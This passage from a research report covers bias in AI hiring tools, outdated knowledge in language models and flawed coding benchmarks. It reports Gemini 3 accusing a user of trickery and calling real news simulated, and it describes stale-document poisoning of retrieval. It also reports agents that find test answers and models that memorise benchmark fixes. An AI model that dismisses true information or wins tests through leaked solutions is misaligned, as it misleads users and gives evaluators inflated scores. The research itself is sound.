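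Other researchers have found the reverse for race. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT model scored CVs with names typical of a particular sex and race. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), the model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. The same review cites research in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, preferred white women's names, or gave less favourable advice to people with names typical of minorities and women. It also cites one study that found a bias against men. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports a model that gave gender and ethnicity hardly any weight.

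These studies differ in several ways that could each change the result.

Wang and colleagues stated a candidate's race, while most other researchers signalled it with a name. A name can also suggest age or social class. A plain statement of race is rare on a real CV and may trigger what the model learned in post-training about discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, which found that different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers and that even the direction of the bias could depend on the signal.

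The same paper describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Switching the model between rating applications one at a time and ranking several together affected the results about as much as the names did.

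*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same CVs with and without names. One Gemini model scored a weak CV lower when it had a name, whether a man's or a woman's, and one Claude model scored a strong CV higher when it had a name.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that earlier tests had removed bias by telling the model not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite instructions not to discriminate, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The earlier prompts were short and artificial, unlike what an employer would send, so this is a distribution shift between the test and real use.

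Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by changing the model's internal calculations. They found the directions in those calculations that correspond to race and sex and neutralised them as the model ran, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with word embeddings. The reduction held in every scenario they tried. They measured it in the model's decisions, whereas Gonen and Goldberg had not measured how the corrected embeddings affected decisions.

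### What post-training changes

To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after that stage. Converted into choices between two otherwise equal candidates, their estimates come to roughly this:

| Candidate chosen | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
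| Black rather than white candidate | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled rather than non-disabled candidate | 49.1% | 47.8% |

On the logarithmic scale, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by a factor of about 5, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates grew by a factor of about 2.5. Much of this happened because the models had barely responded to anything in the CVs before. The weight they gave to qualifications also grew, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5, so sex and race came to matter somewhat more relative to qualifications, and disability less.

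To find out why disabled candidates did not gain as the others did, Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related part of Olmo 3's post-training data. Conversations that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This is a plausible cause, but the team did not test it by retraining the model on balanced data.

Post-training can also introduce a bias against older applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten models before and after this stage, signalling age only by year of graduation. Relative to their behaviour before post-training, the models became 3.6% less likely to invite applicants over 45 than applicants under 35. The shift occurred in eight of the ten models. In Olmo 3, it came from the part of post-training in which the model learns from worked examples.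 That part also did the most to help the model pick well-qualified applicants, so skipping it would be a poor remedy.

The ten models' decisions also became more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it was 21.7% for the worst-affected group. This similarity is good if the models have learned to recognise strong candidates, but an applicant whom they underrate won't gain much by applying to a company that uses a different model.

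### One vendor's tool at 156 employers

These hiring results all come from experiments. Records of decisions about real applicants are much harder to obtain, because vendors and employers rarely share them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Its tool is not a language model. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

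Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Applicants therefore score higher if they resemble existing staff, which may also have been true of Amazon's failed tool. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score at least 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest without a person looking at their applications.

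The researchers checked for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to decide when a hiring process needs a closer look. It compares selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 45%/60% = 0.75, which is below four-fifths (0.8). The difference must also be too large to be a likely result of chance. The usual test divides it by its standard error:

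z = (0.60 − 0.45)/√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.1,

where 0.525 is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, so this tool fails. With only 40 applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be about 1.3 and the tool would pass.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, so there seems to be no adverse impact. The company's researchers reached the same conclusion in 2023, also by pooling all positions.

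Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is wrong here because US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each kind of job, the numbers might be:

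| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 80 | 50 | 1.00 (most selected group) |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, although a Black applicant for a finance job is half as likely as a white applicant to be recommended.

When the team analysed each position separately, the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the tool disadvantaged their group. These figures are corrected for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by chance. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, and large disparities in opposite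 directions, as in the warehouse example, were rare. Pooling therefore hid the problem mostly by mixing the worst positions with many acceptable ones.

If the tool had recommended every group at the same rate as the most selected group for those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

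### What adverse impact does and doesn't prove

The four-fifths rule measures only outcomes. A position may fail it because the classifier was trained on the results of current employees who were mostly of one race, which would be inherited bias. It may also fail because groups differ in how familiar they are with such games, or because the groups applying for that job differ in relevant skills. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict job performance, so they can't tell these causes apart.

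*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that United States law forbids adverse impact only if the employer can't justify it or could have avoided it. An employer can defend a tool by showing that it predicts job performance, and an applicant can reply that a less discriminatory tool would have worked as well. A 2025 executive order has put this area of law under scrutiny.

Vendors have a reason to follow the rule anyway, because a tool that passes it spares employers from defending the tool in court. pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before release. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven of its models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. This is compatible with the later results, because a model can pass the rule when tested on the people in a company's database and still fail it on the applicants for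 a particular job. Epic's sepsis model similarly did worse in Michigan than in the company's own tests. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

### Rejection by every employer

In the same records, among people who applied for four positions, the tool rejected 10% for all four, and among those who applied for ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. On average it rejected 41.8% of applications. If rejections at that rate had been independent across positions, only 0.418⁴, or about 3%, of the first group would have been rejected for all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of the second group for all ten.

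Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate, and still found the excess. They then looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who failed everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

The likely reason is that pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. Forty-two of its models also served more than one employer, so an applicant could receive the same score from two companies. One poor performance in the games could therefore affect someone's applications for most of a year. But some of these people may have been weak candidates for every job they chose, and the study can't rule that out without a measure of ability.

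The researchers also asked pymetrics to run the results of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, though a recommendation only means that a recruiter may look at the application. Under more realistic assumptions about which jobs people apply for, an applicant would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

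### Bias without biased data

The biases described so far start with unfair records or a shortage of examples. Wu, Liu, Bai and Griffiths (2025) showed that language models can also form stereotypes about groups they have never encountered. They borrowed a psychology experiment in which a decision-maker repeatedly assigns members of four invented groups to jobs and learns after each choice whether the person succeeded. Although all four groups were equally able, the models came to assign different groups to different jobs, and divided them more sharply than human participants did.

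The cause is too little exploration. Suppose members of every group succeed as lawyers 80% of the time. A model picks someone from the first group, who does well, so it keeps choosing lawyers from that group. Those choices usually succeed, but the model gets no evidence that the other three groups would have done just as well. If its first choice from the second group happens to fail, it may never pick from that group again. Similarly, the CV screener gets no evidence of how the applicants it rejects would have performed.

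Newer and larger models had more of this bias. The most reliable remedy was to reward the models explicitly for trying different assignments. Removing prejudice from the training text would not help, because the models develop this bias while they work. The problem matters most for agents that make many decisions in a row and remember the results, and a test of single decisions would miss it.

### People who follow biased advice

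Employers often say that their software only advises and a person decides. Researchers at the University of Washington tested this safeguard in 2025 with 528 people, who chose between applicants of different races using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose applicants of each race at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

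The participants were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, and they might have been more careful if they had been. But real recruiters often use such software because they have too many applications to read, which puts pressure on them to be less careful. Human review is of little use unless the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software.

### Mobley v. Workday

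*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, concerns who is responsible when software screens out job applicants. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff says the software blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

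The plaintiffs now want to bring claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination on behalf of applicants across the country. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings in which Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to refuse and to split the existing age claim into individual cases. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three features in dispute, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

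The argument over pymetrics, a different product, bears on this dispute. Workday can point out that results vary between positions, as they did with pymetrics, so one verdict may not suit every applicant. The plaintiffs can answer that a shared tool can disadvantage the same people at many employers, which no single employer's records would reveal. The court has not yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027, it will hear the request to break up the age claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

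## Outdated answers and ignored dates in current models, 2025 to 2026

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's language model Gemini 3 without internet access the day before its release in November 2025. Its pre-training data ended in 2024. Gemini 3 rejected his statement that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that it also called genuine articles and images fake. Once it had access to current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

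An earlier Gemini model had the same fault. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on a Google developer forum, users reported that Gemini 2.5 gave the right date in the Gemini web app but the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One reply explains that the web app gives the model tools for looking up the date.

### Why a model may treat the present as fiction

Search did more to correct Gemini 3's answers than to correct its reasoning. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, collects one user's examples of the model's reasoning with search switched on. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 gave the right name, but its reasoning had described genuine search results from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". In another example, its reasoning described real news reports as "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was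 testing the model. The user found that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time on such theories. One person's examples don't show how often this happens.

The likely cause is the training data. Almost everything written before 2025 about the events of 2026 is a forecast, fiction or a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern will assign a low probability to a real news report from 2026.

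Every model has a cutoff, but the user, who also worked with Claude and GPT models, described the problem as a weakness of Gemini, so post-training may contribute. Developers often train and test models in invented situations, which could train a model to treat a surprising situation as probably a test. A commenter under the post suggests another cause, training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, often along with false claims about the model's situation. A model trained to reject such claims may also reject true ones. Neither explanation comes with experimental evidence. Another commenter suggests a simple remedy, teaching models during training that search results will one day be months newer than their training data.

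### Vietnam's new map

An outdated answer is harder to notice than a rejection of the date, and a model may give one even if it has learned the new fact. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) measured how often this happens using a reform of local government in Vietnam. On 1 July 2025 the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Eleven provinces stayed the same, and the other 52 merged into 23. The reform changed thousands of addresses at once, and official tables give the right answer for each.

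In the main test, Phan and Nguyen gave models the name of a ward or commune with its old district and province and asked which province it was in. For example, Hòa Hiệp commune used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. They asked each question three ways: with no hint, with a phrase such as "as of" and a month and year after the reform, and with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation. The models had to answer without searching.

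A model counted as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province, and only the new one, for at least half of the questions that named the reorganisation. At least 20 of the 67 models passed. The true number may be higher, because three other models returned too many empty answers to count. These are the 20 models' results on questions with no hint:

| Model | Answers that gave only the new province |
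|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (Meta) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 51% |
| Grok-4.7 (xAI) | 41% |
| HY4 (Tencent) | 29% |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 24% |
| The other 14 models | at most 11% each |

Muse-Glimmer had an advantage because its software adds the current date to every conversation. When Phan and Nguyen removed the date, its score fell to 9%.

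Most of the 20 models gave the new answer when the question included a date, and six of them reached 100%. Others did better when the question named the reform. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for 20% of the questions with a date and 78% of those that named the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so for 45% and 68%. Models probably default to the older map because the web has far more text about it.

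As a control, Phan and Nguyen also asked about places whose province had kept its name, so the reform didn't change the right answer. If a date merely prompted a model to guess that something had changed, the model would put these places in the wrong province too. Neither hint changed accuracy on these places by more than 3 percentage points for GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable models with knowledge of the reform. With either hint, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to put some of these places in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on the control fell by 18 to 21 points.

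Naming the reform also helped some models that hadn't learned about it. MiniMax-M3 rose from 0% to 43%, probably by guessing which neighbour a province had merged with. Given only a date, which doesn't mention a merger, it and two similar models scored between 1% and 8%, so the date is the better test of whether a model has learned the new map. Guessing may also account for part of the score of a model that only just passed the 50% mark.

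### What the low scores mean

Someone who names an abolished district may want an answer from the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards under their new names, with no district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, so the wording of the original questions explains much of their low scores. It doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, which still gave the old province for 82% and 49% of the questions, respectively, where the new ward's name had also existed before the reform.

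The strict scoring also doesn't distinguish answers that omit the new province from those that mention it after the old one. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of its answers, but 86% mentioned it, usually after the old one. Someone who reads the whole answer would learn about the change, but a program that takes the first name would usually record the old province. Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone or first in 65% of its answers, and gave the old one followed by the new one in another 30%.

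Even the figure of about half for Sonnet 5.5 is unstable. Across three repeats of the same questions, the model gave the same type of answer every time for only 56% of the questions. With reasoning switched on, the share of answers that gave only the new province fell from 51% to 9%, partly because the model more often named both the old and new provinces.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash knew most of the new provinces but few of the new wards. When the question named the reform, they gave the right new ward for at most 4% of old ones, compared with 65% for Opus 5.5 and 40% for GPT-6. A model can therefore pass a test on a reform's main changes and still be of little use to a delivery company that needs full addresses.

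### Where the date appears

Chatbots usually receive the date in the system prompt, the instructions that the operator supplies before the user's first message. Phan and Nguyen found that this often had little effect. They tested 12 models that knew about the reform, with reasoning turned off. When the system prompt gave the current date, 10 of them still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

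An "as of" date in the question produced fewer answers with only the old province than a date in the system prompt did, in all eight models tested both ways. The share of such answers was 74 points lower for GPT-6 but only 8 points lower for HY4, and the HY4 difference could be due to chance. Reasoning also helped when the date was in the question, and seven of eight models then never gave only the old province. With the date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70% to 78% of their answers, even when they reasoned.

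Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the question sets the period the answer should cover, whereas a date in the system prompt only describes the present, leaving the model to infer that the present matters to the question. They ran these comparisons after seeing their first results and tested only one reform in one language, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to other facts.

A tool that reports the date did not solve the problem either. Five of six models never called it unless instructed to. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of questions but then gave the old province every time. When the date was in the conversation, from a tool or an earlier message, 69% to 99% of answers still named only the old province. A company that handles Vietnamese addresses could avoid many of these errors by adding the date to every question, but it would need to check that the date doesn't worsen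 answers about places that haven't changed.

### Where knowledge cutoffs stand

Whether a model has learned of the reform is also a rough test of how recent its training data are. Of the 13 Claude models that Phan and Nguyen tested, the four oldest failed and the nine later ones passed. The training data of those nine must therefore include some text from around mid-2025 or later. That date is only a minimum, because the data may also cover later events. Failing is weaker evidence of an early cutoff, since a small model may have been trained on the news without retaining it. Of the 26 models that the team ran on its own computers, only Muse-Glimmer passed.

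Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared models' stated knowledge cutoffs with measured ones. They asked multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated facts, such as US inflation in June 2023 or a company's share price at the end of a month. They defined a model's cutoff as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its expected score from guessing and its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. For example, if a model got 80% of the older facts right and would get 27% by guessing, the midpoint would be 53.5%.

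GPT-5's measured cutoff was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. Meta's stated cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B was December 2023, but the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after mid-2021. It still often claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, so asking the model how recent its knowledge was would not have revealed the gap.

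A model can also underreport what it has learned. GPT-5 reported knowing only 38% of the facts, yet it chose the right answer for 61% of those it reported not knowing. This matters when testing a model's forecasts on past events, because a remembered result can look like a successful prediction. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date cut its reports of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, going from 76% to 75%.

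In the Vietnamese results, a date did change the answers themselves, but the task was different. A ward has an old province and a new one, and a later date helps the model choose between them. US inflation in June 2023 has only one value, and the model is supposed to ignore it when given an earlier date. Dates seem to work better for selecting among stored facts than for making a model disregard one.

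### When an agent should check again

An agent needs to know how old its information is as well as what day it is. A language model has no clock running between messages. Unless something in the text gives the time, a conversation that resumes after three months looks the same as one that resumes after three seconds. Cheng and colleagues built a dataset called TicToc to test whether agents allow for such gaps. It has 76 scenarios, which they sorted by how fast the information changes. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by calling its tool again. The team made three versions of every conversation, which differed only in the time before the final question:

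| Speed of change | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

These gaps are averages because the team varied them slightly. GPT-4o wrote most of the conversations from the researchers' examples, and the researchers then checked its output by hand. This left 1,864 conversations, each used with all three gaps, for a total of 5,592 cases.

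For each case, at least five people judged whether the agent should check again. The team discarded the 46% of cases in which the judgments were too uncertain. Of the remaining 3,016, people favoured checking again in 1,112 and answering directly in 1,904. The scores therefore describe fairly clear cases, and a model was "right" if it agreed with people, whether or not the information had really changed.

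Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because the two groups differ in size. An agent that never checked again would agree with people in 1,904 of 3,016 cases, or 63%, without paying any attention to time. Cheng and colleagues instead averaged the results for the two groups:

score = ½ × (share of needed checks made + share of unneeded checks avoided).

The agent that never checks now scores ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, and so does one that always checks. Suppose another agent calls its tool in 80% of the cases that need it and 60% of those that don't. It avoids 40% of the unneeded checks, so it scores ½ × (80% + 40%) = 60%, about the same as the best models.

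Without time stamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With the time on every message, some OpenAI models and larger versions of Qwen3, an Alibaba model, improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models checked more often with time stamps, both when people thought it necessary and when they didn't, although an agent that used the times well would have checked less often in the second case. Models also checked more in longer conversations, even when the gaps were of similar length, so they may have treated the number of messages as a sign of how old the information was.

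The team also told the models how much time had passed, so they didn't have to calculate it. This improved a few models by at most 4 points and did nothing for most, so difficulty with arithmetic isn't the main cause. The Qwen3 models' reasoning suggests that they weren't paying attention to the time stamps. Fewer than 4% of their written chains of reasoning mentioned any time stamp, and allowing the models to reason hardly changed their scores.

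A reminder to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect either. Longer instructions with worked examples of when to check helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but helped most other models very little.

Post-training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In each pair, one response called the tool and the other answered directly. Cases on which people agreed strongly had more influence than close ones. The team trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved by a large margin, and because the test scenarios were new, the models had not simply memorised which topics to check. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so it is less certain how much the training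 would help a leading model.

Cheng and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not measure the best agents at the end of 2026. The Vietnamese tests suggest that a related weakness persists, since several newer models were given the date and did not apply it. However, those tests required models to choose between stored facts, not to decide when to repeat a lookup.

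Agents may also plan badly because they misjudge how long their own work takes. Across 68 tasks, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* found that models overestimated the time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. The models' training text mostly describes how long tasks take people.

### Outdated documents in search results

An agent that does check again may still find an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed or replaced: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year-old doctrine that required courts to defer to federal agencies. A document about that doctrine that was accurate in 2023 would now give a lawyer the wrong rule.

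The team first asked each question without a document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then supplied one outdated document and asked again, so any new error came from the document. When the models were not told to trust the document, it changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers to wrong ones and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the team told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Each percentage is based on only about 50 questions.

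A model that follows the document after such an instruction is arguably doing what the user wants, so the lower figures are the fairer measure of the fault. But the higher figures are relevant in practice because companies often tell their chatbots to rely on the documents supplied. Stronger models also make this error. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without help, but one outdated document made it change 74 of its 83 correct answers about medicine.

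Search corrects outdated knowledge by giving models current documents, which they followed in 97% to 100% of trials, so ignoring documents would be a poor solution. The difficulty is telling which documents still apply. Age alone is not enough to judge by, because some rules from 1990 are still in force and some from last year are not.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 of the reversals. They kept the document the same and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models adjusted their answers only slightly. When the team added the date the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

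The large models could therefore compare two dates once they had the right ones. To test whether this comparison determined the answer, the team copied a model's internal numbers for the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other. This moved the answer strongly towards the one that fitted the copied date. Copying the numbers for the document's date, which was the same in both versions, had almost no effect.

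Search tools can also rank newer documents higher. In the team's tests, this cut the error rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. It is more reliable for publishers to mark when a rule ends and what replaces it, but someone has to keep those records correct.

Phan and Nguyen's tests suggest that putting dates on documents is not enough to prevent outdated answers. When small models that didn't know about Vietnam's reform were given old and new passages together, they gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. Adding a date to each passage lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, but most of them were also larger, so their knowledge may not be the only reason they did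 better.

### Finding the answers that need checking

Searching for every answer takes time and exposes the model to bad documents, so it would help to know which stored facts are likely to be out of date. A model's confidence is a poor guide, because it may be high for a fact that has changed since training ended. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) instead trained a simple classifier to predict, from the numbers inside six open models, whether a fact had changed after the model's cutoff. They used 1,342 facts with known histories, such as who coached a football team.

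The classifier's AUC on facts it had not seen was between 0.80 and 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. Existing methods that look for uncertainty or likely errors scored between 0.49 and 0.56. If an operator could check only a fifth of the answers, the classifier would find 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a method based on the model's uncertainty and 20% for choosing at random.

The model can't have learned about changes that came after its training, so the signal may reflect clues in its training data, such as how often a club replaces its coach. Estimating how quickly facts change identified 49% of the outdated facts on the same budget, so such clues could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. The six models' training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which users of most commercial models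 don't have.

### Medical advice and voting rules

In medicine, the evidence of possible harm comes from experiments. Doctors used to give beta-blockers, a heart drug, routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but experts have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. Ahmed and colleagues asked 12 models about such changes without giving them any documents. Nearly all the answers were right when the advice had changed years before the models' training. On recent changes, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time. The recent questions may have been harder for other reasons, and the study involved no patients. Still, a doctor or patient who relied on these models could have received withdrawn advice.

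Outdated answers about voting rules can also do harm, because the rules change between elections and a voter who misses a deadline can't try again. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

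Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the website. The interface is unlikely to explain most of the errors, since the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website. It can still affect answers, as Gemini 2.5 also gave different dates on Google's two sites. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The 14% combines outdated answers with other mistakes, so it doesn't show how many errors came from outdated knowledge. The test also did not measure whether anyone lost a vote because of an outdated answer.

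## Coding agents that look up the answers to their tests, 2025 to 2026

Search tools help an agent replace outdated facts, but they may also lead it to the answers during a test. Programming benchmarks are especially vulnerable because many of their tasks come from real software projects, whose solutions are public. A model can learn these solutions in training, which is called contamination, but a coding agent can also find them during the test.

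### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an agent can fix real software faults. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects hosted on the website GitHub. When a user reports a fault there, a programmer may submit a fix along with tests, small programs that check whether the code now behaves correctly.

The agent gets the user's report and the project's code repository (all its files) as it stood before the fix. After the agent edits the code, grading software runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

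Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other correct ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user had reported that a program ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI discarded every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem, 68.3% of those reviewed, and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model was 33.2% on the new version and 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar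 difficulty.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a new function to have a name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Another problem's tests covered three faults, but its description covered only one.

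The 59.4% error rate applies only to the sample OpenAI chose, which consisted of problems that o3 often failed. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, barely above the record at the time.

Besides these flaws, which lower scores, OpenAI found contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a feature that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the feature from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of it, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published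 examples but no rates, so the audit doesn't show how many points contamination added.

When some tasks have unstated requirements and models have memorized some of the original fixes, a weaker model can outrank a stronger one. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks have an unstated requirement that a model can meet only if it has memorized the original fix. A model that solves 90% of the other 420 tasks and none of these 80 scores 75.6%. A weaker model that solves 85% of the 420 but has memorized the fixes for 40 of the 80 scores 79.4%.

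OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro instead. The research group Epoch AI still publishes results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

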